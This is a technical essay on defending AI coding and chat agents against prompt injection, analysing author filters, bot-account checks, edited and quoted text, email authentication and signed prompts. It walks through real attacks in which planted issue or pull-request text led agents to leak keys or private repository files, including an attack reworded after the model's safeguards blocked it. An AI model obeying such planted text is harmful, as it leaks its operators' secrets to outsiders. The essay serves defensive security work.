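Of these paths, researchers have studied the starting event most closely. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, examined 1,033 ready-made components that GitHub lists or describes as AI-assisted. A project adds such a component to its own automation and usually writes the prompt itself. They found 453 components with a setting for the prompt and only 21 with a setting for who may start the model. About 300 of the components don't use a language model, but even among the rest, at most 3% have a setting for who may start it. The count covers only declared settings, so it misses components that check permissions internally without offering a choice.

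The team then built a program that traces text from GitHub events into prompts, and ran it on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. It reported 519 possible vulnerabilities. The researchers confirmed that an outsider or low-privilege contributor could exploit 496 of them, 343 of which were previously unknown. They prioritized reporting 187 and had heard back about 26 when they wrote the paper. Maintainers had accepted or fixed 24.

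Their main example comes from the repository of OpenAI's Codex. Any GitHub user could start a workflow there that pasted the title and body of each new issue into a prompt and asked the model to choose labels. A later step applied whatever labels the model returned. An author filter strict enough to stop the injection would also have hidden the issues that the workflow exists to label, so limiting the labels it can apply is the better protection here.

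The other two attacks in Guan's report used the same path. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which looks for security problems in pull requests, pasted the pull request's title into its prompt. A planted title made the agent run commands and publish the project's Anthropic key and GitHub access token as a review finding. Google's Gemini CLI Action, which handles routine coding tasks, included an issue's title, body and comments in its prompt, and Guan's team got it to post its own key in a public comment. Both attacks could start without any action by the project's maintainers. But GitHub withholds stored secrets by default when a pull request comes from an outsider's copy of a repository, so the first attack threatened only projects that had lifted that restriction or whose attacker already had more access.

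In both cases the developers had assumed that the agent would treat text describing the work as material to work on. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, blocked one command the attack used and added a warning to its documentation. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Google added protective wording to its prompt. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's tool still worked in principle, because the agent kept far more tools than a review requires.

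Neither company changed whose text enters the prompt. Leaving out the title of a code change would have been easy, since an agent can review the code without it. But the agent has to read the code itself, and an outsider can plant an instruction there too, so Guan recommends giving such an agent only the tools and credentials its job needs.

### GitLost

Levi reported an attack on GitHub's own Agentic Workflows in *GitLost* on 6 July 2026. Levi works for Noma Security, which sells protection for AI systems. When someone assigned an issue, the tested workflow read its title and body and replied with a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. The planted issue was written to look like a routine request from a sales executive. After a GitHub automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents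 in a public comment. The model's own safeguards had blocked an earlier wording of the instruction.

Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Noma ran the test on its own repositories, and attributes the result largely to excessive permissions. A project has to grant those permissions deliberately, since GitHub's FAQ says a workflow can read other repositories only if someone supplies a separate access token. The design relied on the agent to use such a token only for the project's purposes, even when answering a stranger. The news site Forkast reports that GitHub published no security advisory and instead changed its documentation to describe the risky configuration.

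It is unclear whether integrity filtering would have stopped the attack, because the accounts cited here do not establish whether the default threshold for public repositories applied to Noma's test. Levi's description of the workflow lists its trigger, inputs, output and access but gives no threshold. The accounts in Expert Insights, InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* and SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* do not mention the filter either.

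They also leave open how the issue's text reached the agent and which account wrote it. Whether the filter would have removed the issue depends on both. If someone with no association to the repository wrote the issue and the agent fetched it with a tool call, the filter would have removed it at any threshold above `none`. If the workflow pasted the text into the prompt, the gateway would have had nothing to check. If the researchers posted the issue from an account that owned the test repository, it would have ranked as `approved` by either route. The test would then show what a planted issue can do once an agent reads it, but not whether the filter keeps out strangers' issues.

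A workflow that answers questions from the public has to run with a threshold of `none`, so a project with this use in mind could not have relied on the filter. The role check would not have helped either if it covered only the automation that assigned the issue. That automation may have had trigger permission, but it assigned the issue without checking the text, so its permission did not show that the text was safe.

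The filter would have let the private file through at any threshold, because accepted files in a repository rank as `merged`. GitHub Next acknowledges that integrity filtering cannot prevent leaks from one repository to another. The filter keeps untrusted text away from the agent, whereas a leak sends trusted text to the wrong readers. The same group of settings includes a list of repositories the agent may read, which by default covers every repository its token can reach. Listing only the public repository should have blocked the request for the private file, if the request went through the gateway or `gh`. Withholding the token would have blocked the request by any route.

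## Establishing who wrote a piece of text

An author filter needs a record of who wrote each item it checks. On GitHub, this is the account name and association that come with every comment; in email, the sender's address; and in a chat service, the user's name or ID number. If the record is wrong, the filter assigns the wrong permission level.

### Identical words from different people

Suppose someone comments in the calendar thread that the project is dropping the old date format and asks the agent to delete the code that reads it. The agent should do so if Mira wrote the comment, because it is a decision about her own project. If Max wrote the same words, the agent would be breaking other people's calendars on a stranger's orders.

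*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) bases a proof on a pair of cases like this. The proof applies to any check whose only inputs are the user's request and what the model reads or produces. One such check is the model's own judgement of whether a passage is an instruction.

1. An agent runs twice, with the same request from the user and the same text in front of the model.
2. In the first run, the author of one document has permission for the action that the agent proposes. In the second, a different person wrote the same document and has no such permission.
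3. The check is deterministic, so it always gives the same answer to the same input, and its input contains nothing about authorship.
4. It therefore gives the same answer in both runs. If it allows the action, it is wrong in the second run. If it refuses, it is wrong in the first.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's proof supports the claim that no such check can stop every unauthorised action and still allow every authorised one. They conclude more broadly that no such check can guarantee that an unauthorised action never goes through. Taken literally, that is too strong, because a check that refuses everything does guarantee it, as they point out later in the paper.

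This worst-case result assumes that the model may propose anything and that an attacker can write exactly what an authorised person would have written. The proof needs only one such pair of runs, so it doesn't show how often a text-based check would fail in practice. The result is about actions, but the same steps apply to a filter that decides whether a text may enter the context window.

### How far wording can give a forger away

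Most forgeries are not exact copies, and small differences may expose them. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* puts a limit on how much those differences can help. Its theorem concerns a checker that reads some text, including one record with a value in it, such as a bank account number, and decides whether the agent may use that value in a sensitive action. Let P_L be the probability distribution of everything the checker reads when a legitimate source wrote the record, and P_A the distribution when an attacker wrote it. Let p_L and p_A be the probabilities that the checker permits the action in each case. Then

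p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

TV is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions. It is the largest difference, over all sets of possible texts, between the probability that a genuine text falls in the set and the probability that a forged one does. It is 0 if both sources produce each text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

Suppose the calendar program downloads a list of public holidays, and an agent updates the download address whenever a notice gives a new one. Notices come in three wordings, and the address in a notice doesn't indicate who wrote it.

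| Wording | Share of genuine notices | Share of forged notices |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | 60% | 40% |
| Brief | 30% | 30% |
| Urgent | 10% | 30% |

A checker that accepts only formal notices lets through 60% of genuine notices and 40% of forged ones, a gap of 20 percentage points. One that also accepts brief notices lets through 90% of genuine notices and 70% of forged ones, so the gap is the same. No checker can achieve a larger gap, because the total variation distance between genuine and forged notices is 0.2. Letting through at least 90% of genuine notices therefore means accepting at least 70% of forgeries. If the forger learns to use the three wordings in the same proportions as the real sender, the gap falls to zero.

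The checker sees only the text, so its probability of accepting a given text can't depend on who wrote it. Genuine and forged notices can therefore be accepted at different rates only to the extent that their wordings differ. This holds even if the checker decides partly at random, a case the *Conflux* proof does not cover. A better prompt or a stronger model doesn't change this limit, because the checker still has only the text to work from.

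By the same theorem, a checker reaches this limit if it accepts exactly those texts that are more likely to be genuine than forged. Building one would require knowing the distributions of both genuine and forged texts, and the attacker chooses the distribution of forged texts. Real checkers may therefore fall well short of the limit.

Detectors can potentially be very accurate on some attacks. Max's comment addresses an AI agent and asks for something unrelated to the bug. Ordinary bug reports don't do this, so a detector has a fair chance of catching the comment. A notice with a false address is much harder to catch when it looks just like a genuine one.

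Knowing who wrote some of the text does not remove the limit for the rest. If Mira tells the agent to use whatever address the latest notice gives, proof that Mira wrote the request doesn't help show who wrote the notice. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* proves that the same bound applies to the notice until the system authenticates its source. An author filter therefore needs a reliable record of who wrote each item it admits.

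Neither paper establishes that such records are accurate. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt propose a rule that lets an action proceed only if everyone who influenced it could have taken it, but the rule's guarantee assumes a correct record of who those people were. They give an example of a record that is accurate for every message but incomplete. An attacker controls a relay that delivers a trusted person's harmless message and holds back another person's conflicting message. The record correctly names the author of the delivered message, but not the attacker who chose it. In Mira's thread, someone able to suppress her reply could remove the warning about existing files without writing anything.

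### Accounts whose names end in "[bot]"

Programs can also have accounts on GitHub. A GitHub App is a program that acts under its own name, which ends in "[bot]". *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, June 2026) describes a flaw in how Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action handled such accounts.

 The action runs Anthropic's coding agent as part of a project's automation, and by default only people with write access may start it.

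The code that enforced this rule first checked the account's name and, if it ended in "[bot]", approved the run without looking up any permissions. Its developers had assumed that only apps installed by a project's administrators could act on the project. But anyone can create an app, and an app can open issues and pull requests in any public repository, even one where nobody has installed it. The suffix shows that an account belongs to a program, but not what permissions the program has in the project.

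An outsider could therefore start an agent run on text they chose. If that text steered the agent, the outsider could obtain credentials with write access to the project's code. The action's own source repository used a similar workflow, so an attacker could have altered the code that other projects download from it.

One of the action's two modes also checked with GitHub whether the account belonged to a human. RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic added this check to the other mode four days later. According to a comment in the new code, the check is meant to prevent bots from triggering each other in loops.

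OpenAI's *codex action*, the equivalent component for Codex, had an option, off by default, that let all apps and bot accounts skip the write-access check. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* reports that the option's code tested for the same suffix and didn't distinguish apps the project had installed from other apps. Anthropic's action had the same weakness if a project chose to allow all bots.

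Listing the permitted bots by name is narrower, but if a project lists an app whose name nobody has registered, an attacker can register it. Listing a registered name may not be enough either. Many projects let Dependabot, GitHub's program for updating the outside code a project uses, start their agents. Wiz found that an outsider could make Dependabot appear to be the account behind the outsider's own pull request. The name was genuine, but it identified the last account to act on the pull request, not the author of its contents.

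After Wiz's research, OpenAI added a setting for naming individual bots and stopped automatically trusting Dependabot. Anthropic clarified in its documentation that the bots a project allows are not required to have write access. Each project still has to find out what its listed bots can do and who can make them act. A sounder check would query GitHub to see whether the project has installed the bot's app and which permissions the app has in that project.

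### Names that users can change

Chat services usually let people choose their display names. OpenClaw, an agent that people can reach through services such as Slack and Discord, has a list of users who may give it instructions. OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, reports that the Slack version of this list could identify users by display name. Someone who changed their name to match a listed user's could receive that user's access. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53823*, the attacker needed only membership of the Slack workspace and a way to read or guess a listed name.

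Version 2026.5.3 fixed this by accepting only the permanent identifiers that Slack assigns to its users. Operators can turn name matching back on through a setting whose name starts with "dangerously". NVD's *CVE-2026-53849* records the same flaw in the Discord list. OpenClaw's developers fixed that flaw in version 2026.5.7.

OpenClaw's developers had already fixed a related problem with Discord names. OpenClaw simplified each name before comparing it with the list, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25425 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) reports that two different names could come out the same. An outsider might therefore match an entry without copying the listed name exactly. Version 2026.2.22 looked up the permanent identifier where it could and warned operators who had listed names, but it still accepted names so that existing lists would keep working.

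An administrator who sees a stable identifier in a list, such as a string of letters and digits, can't tell whether it belongs to Mira or to someone who left last year. Software can solve this problem by showing the current name beside the identifier but comparing only the identifier.

### Text that someone else has edited

A permanent identifier can correctly show who opened an issue and still be misleading about its text, which can be edited later. Copilot's 2025 flaw involved authors changing their own issues after a maintainer had looked at them. RyotaK found a case in which an outsider could change a trusted person's issue.

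Anyone could start Anthropic's sample workflow for sorting new issues, and its agent held a credential that could edit every issue in the repository. RyotaK showed that a planted issue could lead the agent to reveal this credential in a public summary of the run. An outsider could then use the credential to rewrite a maintainer's issue before a second, more powerful agent fetched it. The second agent's permission check would still pass because it tested who had opened the issue, not who had written its current text.

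Many projects had copied the sample. On 17 February 2026, before RyotaK published these findings, someone exploited a similar misconfiguration in the repository of Cline, another coding agent.

Anthropic turned off the public summaries by default and changed the action to ignore any issue or comment edited after the event that started the run. This stops the attack RyotaK described, but it also makes the action ignore honest corrections. Edits made before that event still get through. If an outsider rewrote one of Mira's old issues on Monday and Mira asked the agent to fix the issue on Tuesday, the action would accept the edited text, and Mira would have to notice the change herself.

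The cutoff also has to come from the right event. Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a flaw in runs that begin when a maintainer adds a certain label to an issue. The action checked the permissions of the person who started the run by adding the label. But it took the cutoff from the label's most recent addition, whoever had made it, and treated that as the event that had started the run. A collaborator with the Triage role, who can manage labels but can't change code or start the agent, could therefore move the cutoff and get a later comment into a run that a maintainer had authorised.

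Jha, whose company CodeAnt AI sells security testing, tested this on local copies with made-up credentials. The maintainer's task was to copy a value from the thread into a file, and the collaborator's comment gave a false value but no instructions to the agent. The agent wrote the false value into the file and pushed the change when the cutoff moved, but never received the comment when the cutoff stayed in place. A real attack would also need good timing and a task that used the planted data. Anthropic rated the flaw as high severity, and as of 24 August 2026 Jha knew of no confirmed fix.

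Jha recommends that the action identify the exact event that started the run and keep the data that came with it, instead of reconstructing them later. For a whole thread, the software could save a copy of every comment when Mira starts the agent and give the agent that copy, so that later edits would not affect what it reads. The copy would still contain earlier edits, and the filter would need a record of who made them. GitHub's edit history can help, but the 2025 attack on Copilot showed that an author can delete entries from it.

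### Compromised accounts

None of these checks helps if an attacker takes over Mira's account, because the filter ranks the attacker's comments as hers. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt assume sound authentication, and *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* assumes that the attacker has neither the secret keys nor control of a trusted channel, so their guarantees don't cover a stolen account.

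An attacker who steals an account gains most from steering the agent when that account can't change code itself. Since GitHub's filter also ranks an organisation's read-only members at `approved`, the attacker needs to steal only the least protected of their accounts. This is another reason to base the level on write permission in projects where an agent changes code.

The project can block the account once someone discovers the takeover. Until then, only the limits on the agent's tools and a review of its output can stop the attacker.

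### What email authentication establishes

Anyone can write any sender's name on an email, so mail systems use three standards to check where a message came from. All three deal with domains, the part of an address after the @ sign.

| Standard | What it checks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SPF (Sender Policy Framework) | Whether the sending server may use the domain in the return address, which the mail servers exchange during delivery | Whether that domain matches the address the reader sees |
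| DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) | Whether the owner of a named domain signed the message | Whether that domain has anything to do with the stated author |
| DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) | Whether SPF or DKIM passed for a domain that matches the one in the From line | Which person at that domain sent the message |

*DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) describes how a domain's owner can "claim some responsibility" for a message by signing it. The signer may be the author's organisation or a service that passed the message along, and the standard separates the signer's identity from the author's by design.

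DMARC connects these checks to the From line. Under its strict setting, the domain that passed must be identical to the one in the From line. Under the relaxed setting, the two need only belong to the same organisation, so mail from a company's newsletter server can pass under the company's main domain. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the current version of the standard, says that a pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised its use, not that the message is safe. The standard does not cover display names, lookalike domains, individual senders or message content.

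Suppose Mira's email assistant may read messages only from people she works with. A DMARC pass for her employer's domain shows that the employer authorised the message's use of that domain, but not which employee wrote it. A pass for a public webmail service shows even less, since strangers share the domain. The filter should therefore require a DMARC pass and also check the full address, not the display name, against Mira's list of approved addresses. It still relies on the mail provider to stop one customer from sending under another's address.

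A failure is weaker evidence than a pass. Herr and Levine note that some messages fail even though the domain's owner authorised them, so a filter that requires a pass will skip some genuine mail. That is probably acceptable for an assistant that can send money or documents, as long as Mira can still see the skipped messages.

### Signed prompts and signed context

A digital signature can tie a text to a key instead of a domain. The signer's software computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes.

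Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, apply this to agents. When a user's request leads an agent to write further prompts, for instance one for each document it has to search, the software signs every prompt together with an identifier, a reference to the prompt it came from and a list of what it permits:

σ = Sign(H(text ‖ id ‖ parent ‖ policy ‖ metadata), K_agent)

Here H is the hash function, ‖ joins the fields and K_agent is the agent's private key. Each new prompt also includes the user's original request and its signature, so a checker can trace the prompt back to the request and confirm that nobody added permissions along the way.

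They protect the agent's record of the conversation with a chain of hashes. After each step, the software computes

H_{n+1} = SHA256(H_n ‖ σ_invocation ‖ result),

where SHA256 is a standard hash function, H_n is the previous hash, σ_invocation is the signature on the request that the agent made, and the result is what came back. If someone later inserts a false message or alters a result, the hashes no longer match. A sequence number prevents an attacker from reusing an old signed request.

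Signatures would solve some of the problems with edited text. If Mira's approval of an issue included a signature over the issue's exact wording, the agent's software could detect any later change, regardless of who made it or what the edit history showed. The signature would also remain valid if Mira changed her display name, because the check depends on her key.

But in Rajagopalan and Rao's design, the software signs each new prompt with the agent's key. If Max's comment leads the model to write a harmful prompt, that prompt also gets a valid signature. The chain of hashes has the same limitation. When a tool fetches the calendar thread, the chain accurately records that the tool returned those five items, including Max's comment. The permissions attached to the prompts can still block a forbidden action, but the signatures don't identify Max's comment as text the agent should disregard.

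Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their system does not verify intent or prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions. They report that it detected every attack in six categories with no false alarms. The paper describes a representative attack for each category but leaves the full evaluation details to later appendices, so it is hard to judge how demanding the tests were.

Even a signature made with Mira's key would show only that someone with the key signed those bytes. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* proposes authenticating each of a user's messages on arrival, and treats anything the user pastes into a message as the user's own. Under that rule, all of Mira's reply in the calendar thread would pass every check, including the half that Max wrote.

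## Quoted, forwarded and copied text

With a threshold of `approved`, GitHub's filter removes Max's comment from the calendar thread but admits Mira's reply, which quotes it. This is *laundering*, in which untrusted text gains a higher integrity level because a trusted person or program repeats it.

Laundering can happen even when everyone is careful and honest. People quote each other to make their answers clear, mail programs copy the earlier exchange under each reply, and bots paste in text from other sites. The filter correctly identifies who sent each message but wrongly treats the sender as the author of all its text.

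### Which copies keep a record of the author

How much software can find out about the original author depends on how the text was copied.

| Form of copying | Example | What the software can learn about the original author |
|---|---|---|
| A chat service's reply or quote function | Mira replies to Max's message in Discord | Usually the identifier of the original message, which leads to the account that sent it |
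| Thread history | Mira answers in a Slack thread, and the agent's software fetches the earlier messages | The sender of each message |
| Pasting | Mira copies Max's words into her own comment | Nothing, or only a mark showing that the words are a quotation |
| Forwarded email | A colleague forwards a customer's complaint | A few lines of text naming the customer, or the complete original if the colleague attached it |
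| Copying by a bot | Dependabot adds a library's release notes to a pull request | Whatever the bot's developers included, often a link |

GitHub's quote button copies the selected words into the new comment with a ">" in front, but GitHub's record of the comment lists only Mira as its author.

For chat replies and thread history, the software has the author's identity, so failing to check it is an ordinary bug that developers can fix. Pasting has no complete fix, because once Mira has pasted Max's sentences without quotation marks, nothing in the message distinguishes them from hers.

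### Thread history in OpenClaw

The chat agent OpenClaw had the fixable kind of bug on four services in early 2026. When someone on its list of permitted users replied in a Slack thread, OpenClaw fetched the thread's first message and earlier replies to give the model context. GCVE's *GHSA-QM77-8QJP-4VCM* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that OpenClaw did not check whether the senders of those messages were on the list.

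Suppose the calendar thread had taken place in Slack, with only Mira on the list. Max could not have started the agent, but Mira's reply would have brought Max's comment into the context window. The designers assumed that checking the person who started the run also covered the text fetched for it. Version 2026.4.2 fixed this by applying the list to the fetched messages too.

Three other services had the same problem. Corgea's *Matrix thread root and reply context bypass sender allowlist* describes it in Matrix, an open chat network. GCVE's *GHSA-CHFM-XGC4-47RJ* (2026) covers Microsoft Teams, and OSV's *GHSA-877v-w3f5-3pcq* (2026) covers the workplace chat service Feishu. AntAISecurityLab reported all four.

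| Service | Identifier | Text that escaped the check | Fixed in | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Teams | CVE-2026-41365 | Thread history | 2026.3.31 | Medium according to the maintainers, low in the database entry |
| Matrix | CVE-2026-41376 | A thread's first message and the message someone replied to | 2026.3.31 | Medium |
| Feishu | CVE-2026-41406 | Quoted messages, a thread's first message and its history | 2026.3.31 | Medium |
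| Slack | CVE-2026-41358 | A thread's first message and its history | 2026.4.2 | Low |

OSV's *CVE-2026-41358* (2026) scores the Slack flaw at 2.3 out of 10 because its effect on the system is limited and an attacker has to wait for a listed person to act. That wait may be short in a busy team, where people often reply to threads.

The public records differ on what an attacker gains. NVD's *CVE-2026-41376 Detail* describes attackers fetching Matrix messages that the list should have filtered, which sounds like a way to read other people's conversations. VulnCheck's *Sender Allowlist Bypass via Graph API Thread History* describes the Teams flaw similarly. But VulnCheck's *Sender Allowlist Bypass via Slack Thread Context* describes attackers using a listed person's reply to get their own messages into the model's context. This last description fits the fixes better, because they limit what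 the model reads.

### A bypass or a hardening matter

OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* classifies a report that only shows that the "model can see quoted/historical text from non-allowlisted senders" as a hardening finding, meaning a suggestion for extra protection, which is less serious than a security flaw. To establish a security flaw, the report must also show that someone got past a trust boundary. An older version of OpenClaw's security guide gives authentication, policy and the sandbox as examples of such boundaries.

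The advisories take a different view. OpenClaw's maintainers judged the Feishu flaw real because their security policy makes no exception for outsiders who get past the sender list. The Slack advisory falls in between, calling the flaw a bypass of sender controls on thread context but not a direct bypass of the channel's authorisation.

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* helps explain the documentation's position. Each gateway, the server that connects an agent to its chat services, is meant for one person or for a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message a tool-using agent shares its authority. Under this model, a teammate's message in the context window is not an intrusion. This makes sense for a family chat, but less so for a company workspace with contractors and guests, where the operator may have made a list because they don't trust everyone there.

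The two sides disagree about what the list is for. OpenClaw's *Groups* says that by default the list controls only trigger permission, not which quoted or earlier messages the model sees. An operator who relied on it as an author filter expected more than this documentation describes, although the advisories treated the same expectation as reasonable. "Bypass" is the more useful label for that operator, because an outsider's text reaches the model whatever the maintainers call it, and operators are more likely to install a security fix than an optional improvement.

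### Three settings for context visibility

OpenClaw has a separate setting, `contextVisibility`, for the text that accompanies a request. According to the documentation for release 2026.6.9, some services filtered this text by sender, others passed it on as received, and the new modes were planned. The current documentation lists eleven services that apply the setting, including Slack, Discord, Matrix and Microsoft Teams.

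Suppose the five items from the calendar thread appeared in a Discord channel, with only Mira on the list. Mira uses Discord's reply function instead of pasting Max's comment, and writes only her own line, which mentions the agent by name.

| Setting | What the software can add to Mira's message |
|---|---|
| `all` (the default) | The rest of the thread, including Max's comment |
| `allowlist` | Only Mira's original report |
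| `allowlist_quote` | Mira's original report and Max's comment |

The last setting keeps the one message that a listed person explicitly replied to, whoever sent it. Mira wants the agent to receive Sol's test file and not Max's instruction, but she replied to Max, so the agent gets the instruction instead. If she had replied to Sol's message, the agent would have received the test file. The setting works well when people reply to useful messages and badly when they reply to reject something.

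The default may also undo the fixes from the spring. Under `all`, OpenClaw keeps accompanying text as received. Its Matrix documentation applies this to replies and thread openings, the same text that bypassed the list in the Matrix advisory, and mentions no exception for the earlier fix. An operator who wants the list to cover thread history should therefore set `allowlist` explicitly and test it with a message from an unlisted account.

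These settings filter only what the chat service supplies alongside a message, so they don't affect pasted text. If Mira pasted Max's comment into her own message, the agent would read it under all three settings.

The agent would also read it with Mira's tools available. OpenClaw chooses the tools for a run based on who requested it. Its *Hardened baselines* warns that this doesn't authenticate quoted, forwarded or fetched text, so another person's words can influence a run the owner started. Under the rule David C passes on, the agent's privileges would instead drop to Max's. OpenClaw recommends restricting the agent's tools, running it in a sandbox and using separate gateways for people who don't trust each other.

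### Forwarded email

Suppose Mira's email assistant reads only authenticated messages from her colleagues. A colleague forwards a customer's complaint and asks the assistant to deal with it. The message passes every check on its sender, but the customer wrote nearly all of the text, and the filter would have rejected an email sent directly by the customer.

Mail programs usually forward a message by copying it into the body of a new one, under a few lines that give the original sender, date and subject. Those lines are ordinary text, so the colleague can edit them, and the customer can type similar lines into the complaint to fake an earlier message from Mira's manager. A program that assigns trust by reading these lines can therefore rank the customer's words too high.

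Forwarding the complaint as an attachment preserves more evidence, because the new message contains the original as a separate item with its own headers and any signature from the sender's domain. If the original is unchanged and the domain still publishes the right key, software can verify which domain signed it and rank the complaint separately from the colleague's note.

Long email exchanges cause the same problem even when nobody forwards anything. Many mail programs copy the whole earlier conversation under each reply, so after ten replies a message from Mira may contain text from everyone who took part. The lines that introduce each quotation vary with the mail program and the language, and people often answer in the middle of the quoted text.

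Mail rules can forward messages automatically. A colleague might set up a rule that forwards every message containing the word "invoice" to the assistant. Those messages arrive from the colleague's address, though the colleague may never have read them. Some mail systems can redirect messages instead, which keeps the original sender in the From line. This is safer because an author filter then checks the permissions of the person who wrote the message.

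### Bots that copy outside text

When Dependabot proposes an update to a library, it often includes the new version's release notes in the pull request. The people who wrote those notes may never have posted in Mira's project. But Dependabot opens its pull requests from a branch of the repository itself, so the notes start at `approved`, and they rise to `merged` if Mira merges the update.

The library's developers already have power over the calendar program because their code runs inside it, but the agent may hold credentials that the program doesn't. Release notes can also contain text from people who don't control the library. GitHub can generate notes from the titles of merged pull requests, so someone who once corrected a spelling mistake in the library may have written a line that ends up in Mira's project.

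A bot's developers are in the best position to fix this. When a bot copies the notes, its software has access to their source and could attach it as data for the filter to check. If the bot posts the notes and its own text as a single comment, the filter has to reconstruct the source afterwards.

OpenClaw had a related flaw in messages between its sessions, which are separate conversations with the agent. An advisory in GitLab's database reports that OpenClaw saved these messages with the role "user" and no record of their origin. The model could therefore mistake text from another session for a direct instruction from its user. OpenClaw relied on how a message arrived to identify who wrote it. Storing the origin with each message would correct this.

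GitLab's *GHSA-x2ff-j5c2-ggpr* (2026) describes a similar problem with Slack's buttons and forms. OpenClaw could accept input from them before fully checking the sender, so a workspace member without permission could add text to an active session as a system event. The software needs to check the sender before turning the input into an event, because afterwards the text appears to come from the system.

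### Whether quoting is endorsement

GitHub's filter and `allowlist_quote` both treat quoting as endorsement. The filter gives quoted words the level of the person who quotes them, and `allowlist_quote` admits a stranger's message because a trusted person replied to it.

There is a reasonable case for this, because a person who quotes something has chosen to include it and has probably read at least part of it. Suppose Mira pastes Sol's calendar file into a comment and asks the agent to use it as a test. Her request makes no sense without the file, and she would be surprised if the agent had not received it.

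But people also quote things to warn about them, ask about them or refute them. Mira quoted Max to say the comment was off topic. A colleague might forward a demand for payment to ask whether it is genuine, and a maintainer might quote a proposed fix to explain why it would damage people's files. In these cases, quoting raises the level of hostile or mistaken text because a careful person noticed a problem with it.

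Software could try to infer from Mira's wording whether she approves of what she quotes. A language model would probably interpret "this is off topic" correctly in most cases. But it would have to read Max's text alongside Mira's, and Max could write the comment to influence the result.

A user may approve a file for a limited purpose. When Mira asks the agent to use Sol's file as a test, she has not agreed to let the agent obey any instructions in it, but the filter can't admit the file only as evidence.

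The case against is stronger for threads like Mira's, where a thumbs-up can show approval less ambiguously than a quotation. The filter can treat a quotation as a sign that Mira has seen the words, and wait for a separate act before it raises their permission level. Email sent directly to an assistant is different because a colleague may forward a message and ask whether it is a scam, which the assistant can't answer without reading it. The colleague has permitted the assistant to read the message but not to follow its instructions. The safest arrangement is to handle the request in a run that cannot send money, open links or write to anyone except the colleague.

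### Remedies for Mira's reply

The table compares five of the ways developers could change the filter, with the threshold set to `approved`. It covers Mira's actual reply and a comment in which she quotes Sol's file and asks the agent to use it. Both mark the quotation with GitHub's ">".

| Remedy | What the agent reads when Mira quotes Max | What the agent reads when Mira quotes Sol's file |
|---|---|---|
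| Strip all quotations | Mira's warning | Mira's request, without the file |
| Label each span (stretch of text) separately | Mira's warning | Mira's request, without the file |
| Give the message the lowest level of any span | Nothing | Nothing |
| Find the original author | Mira's warning | Mira's request, and the file if someone has endorsed Sol's comment |
| Ask Mira | Mira's warning | Mira's request and the file |

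**Stripping quotations** is the easiest to build. The software deletes every line that GitHub displays as a quotation, including quotations from other maintainers and from Mira's own earlier comments. If Mira quotes a question and answers "yes, but only for new files", the agent receives her answer without the question. Stripping misses any text that Mira pastes without a quotation mark, and most text that bots copy.

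**Labelling each span** applies the filter's rule to parts of a message. In a message with spans s₁ to sₙ, the filter admits sᵢ only if L(sᵢ) ≥ m. In a chat service that identifies the author of a quotation, this would keep a quotation from another maintainer and remove one from Max. GitHub doesn't identify the quotation's author, so the software has to assume the lowest level, and the result is the same as stripping.

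Span labels also depend on finding exactly where each quotation ends. If Mira pastes two paragraphs of Max's and puts a ">" only before the first, the second gets her level. Email is harder because people write their answers between lines of quoted text. Text that Mira pastes with no mark looks like her own writing.

**Taking the lowest level** replaces the separate decisions with one for the whole message:

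L(message) = min(L(s₁), …, L(sₙ)).

Mira's line ranks as `approved` and Max's words rank as `none`, so the reply ranks as `none` and the agent loses Mira's warning about existing files. In a long email exchange, one outsider's message would lower the rank of every later reply that included it. The rule's advantage over span labels is that the software only has to detect that a message contains someone else's text, so it can misjudge where a quotation ends and still reach the right result. The rule fails when copied text is pasted with no sign that it was copied. Systems that carry labels through computations use a similar rule when they combine data from several sources.

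**Finding the original author** provides the information needed for span labels. A chat reply usually contains the original message's identifier, so the software can fetch that message and check its sender. It should also compare the quotation with the original, because the quotation may omit or add words, and the author may have edited the original. For a quotation on GitHub, the software can search the thread for the same words and find Max's comment.

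The software should raise a quote to Mira's level only if the words match what she wrote. If a link were enough, Max could get a false statement raised to her level by attributing it to her and linking to one of her real comments.

This remedy fails when the software cannot reach the original of a quotation, for example because it is in a private channel or on another service. If Max deletes the comment after Mira has quoted it, a search of the current thread does not find the original. The search also misses text that Mira has reworded or translated, and the software must extract the text from a screenshot before it can search for it.

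When a quotation is ambiguous, the software could resolve it by **asking the quoter**. When Mira starts the agent, the software could show her the quotation from Max and ask whether the agent should read it. She would refuse, but she would agree if asked about Sol's file. The software should save her answer with the exact text she was shown, so that her approval doesn't carry over if the text is later edited.

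These questions take up Mira's attention. One per run is tolerable, but somebody who sees twenty may start approving them without reading. Nobody is present to answer during a scheduled run, and if a bot copied the release notes, a maintainer would have to answer for it. The software also can't ask about a quotation it hasn't detected, unless it asks people to confirm that they wrote every word of every message.

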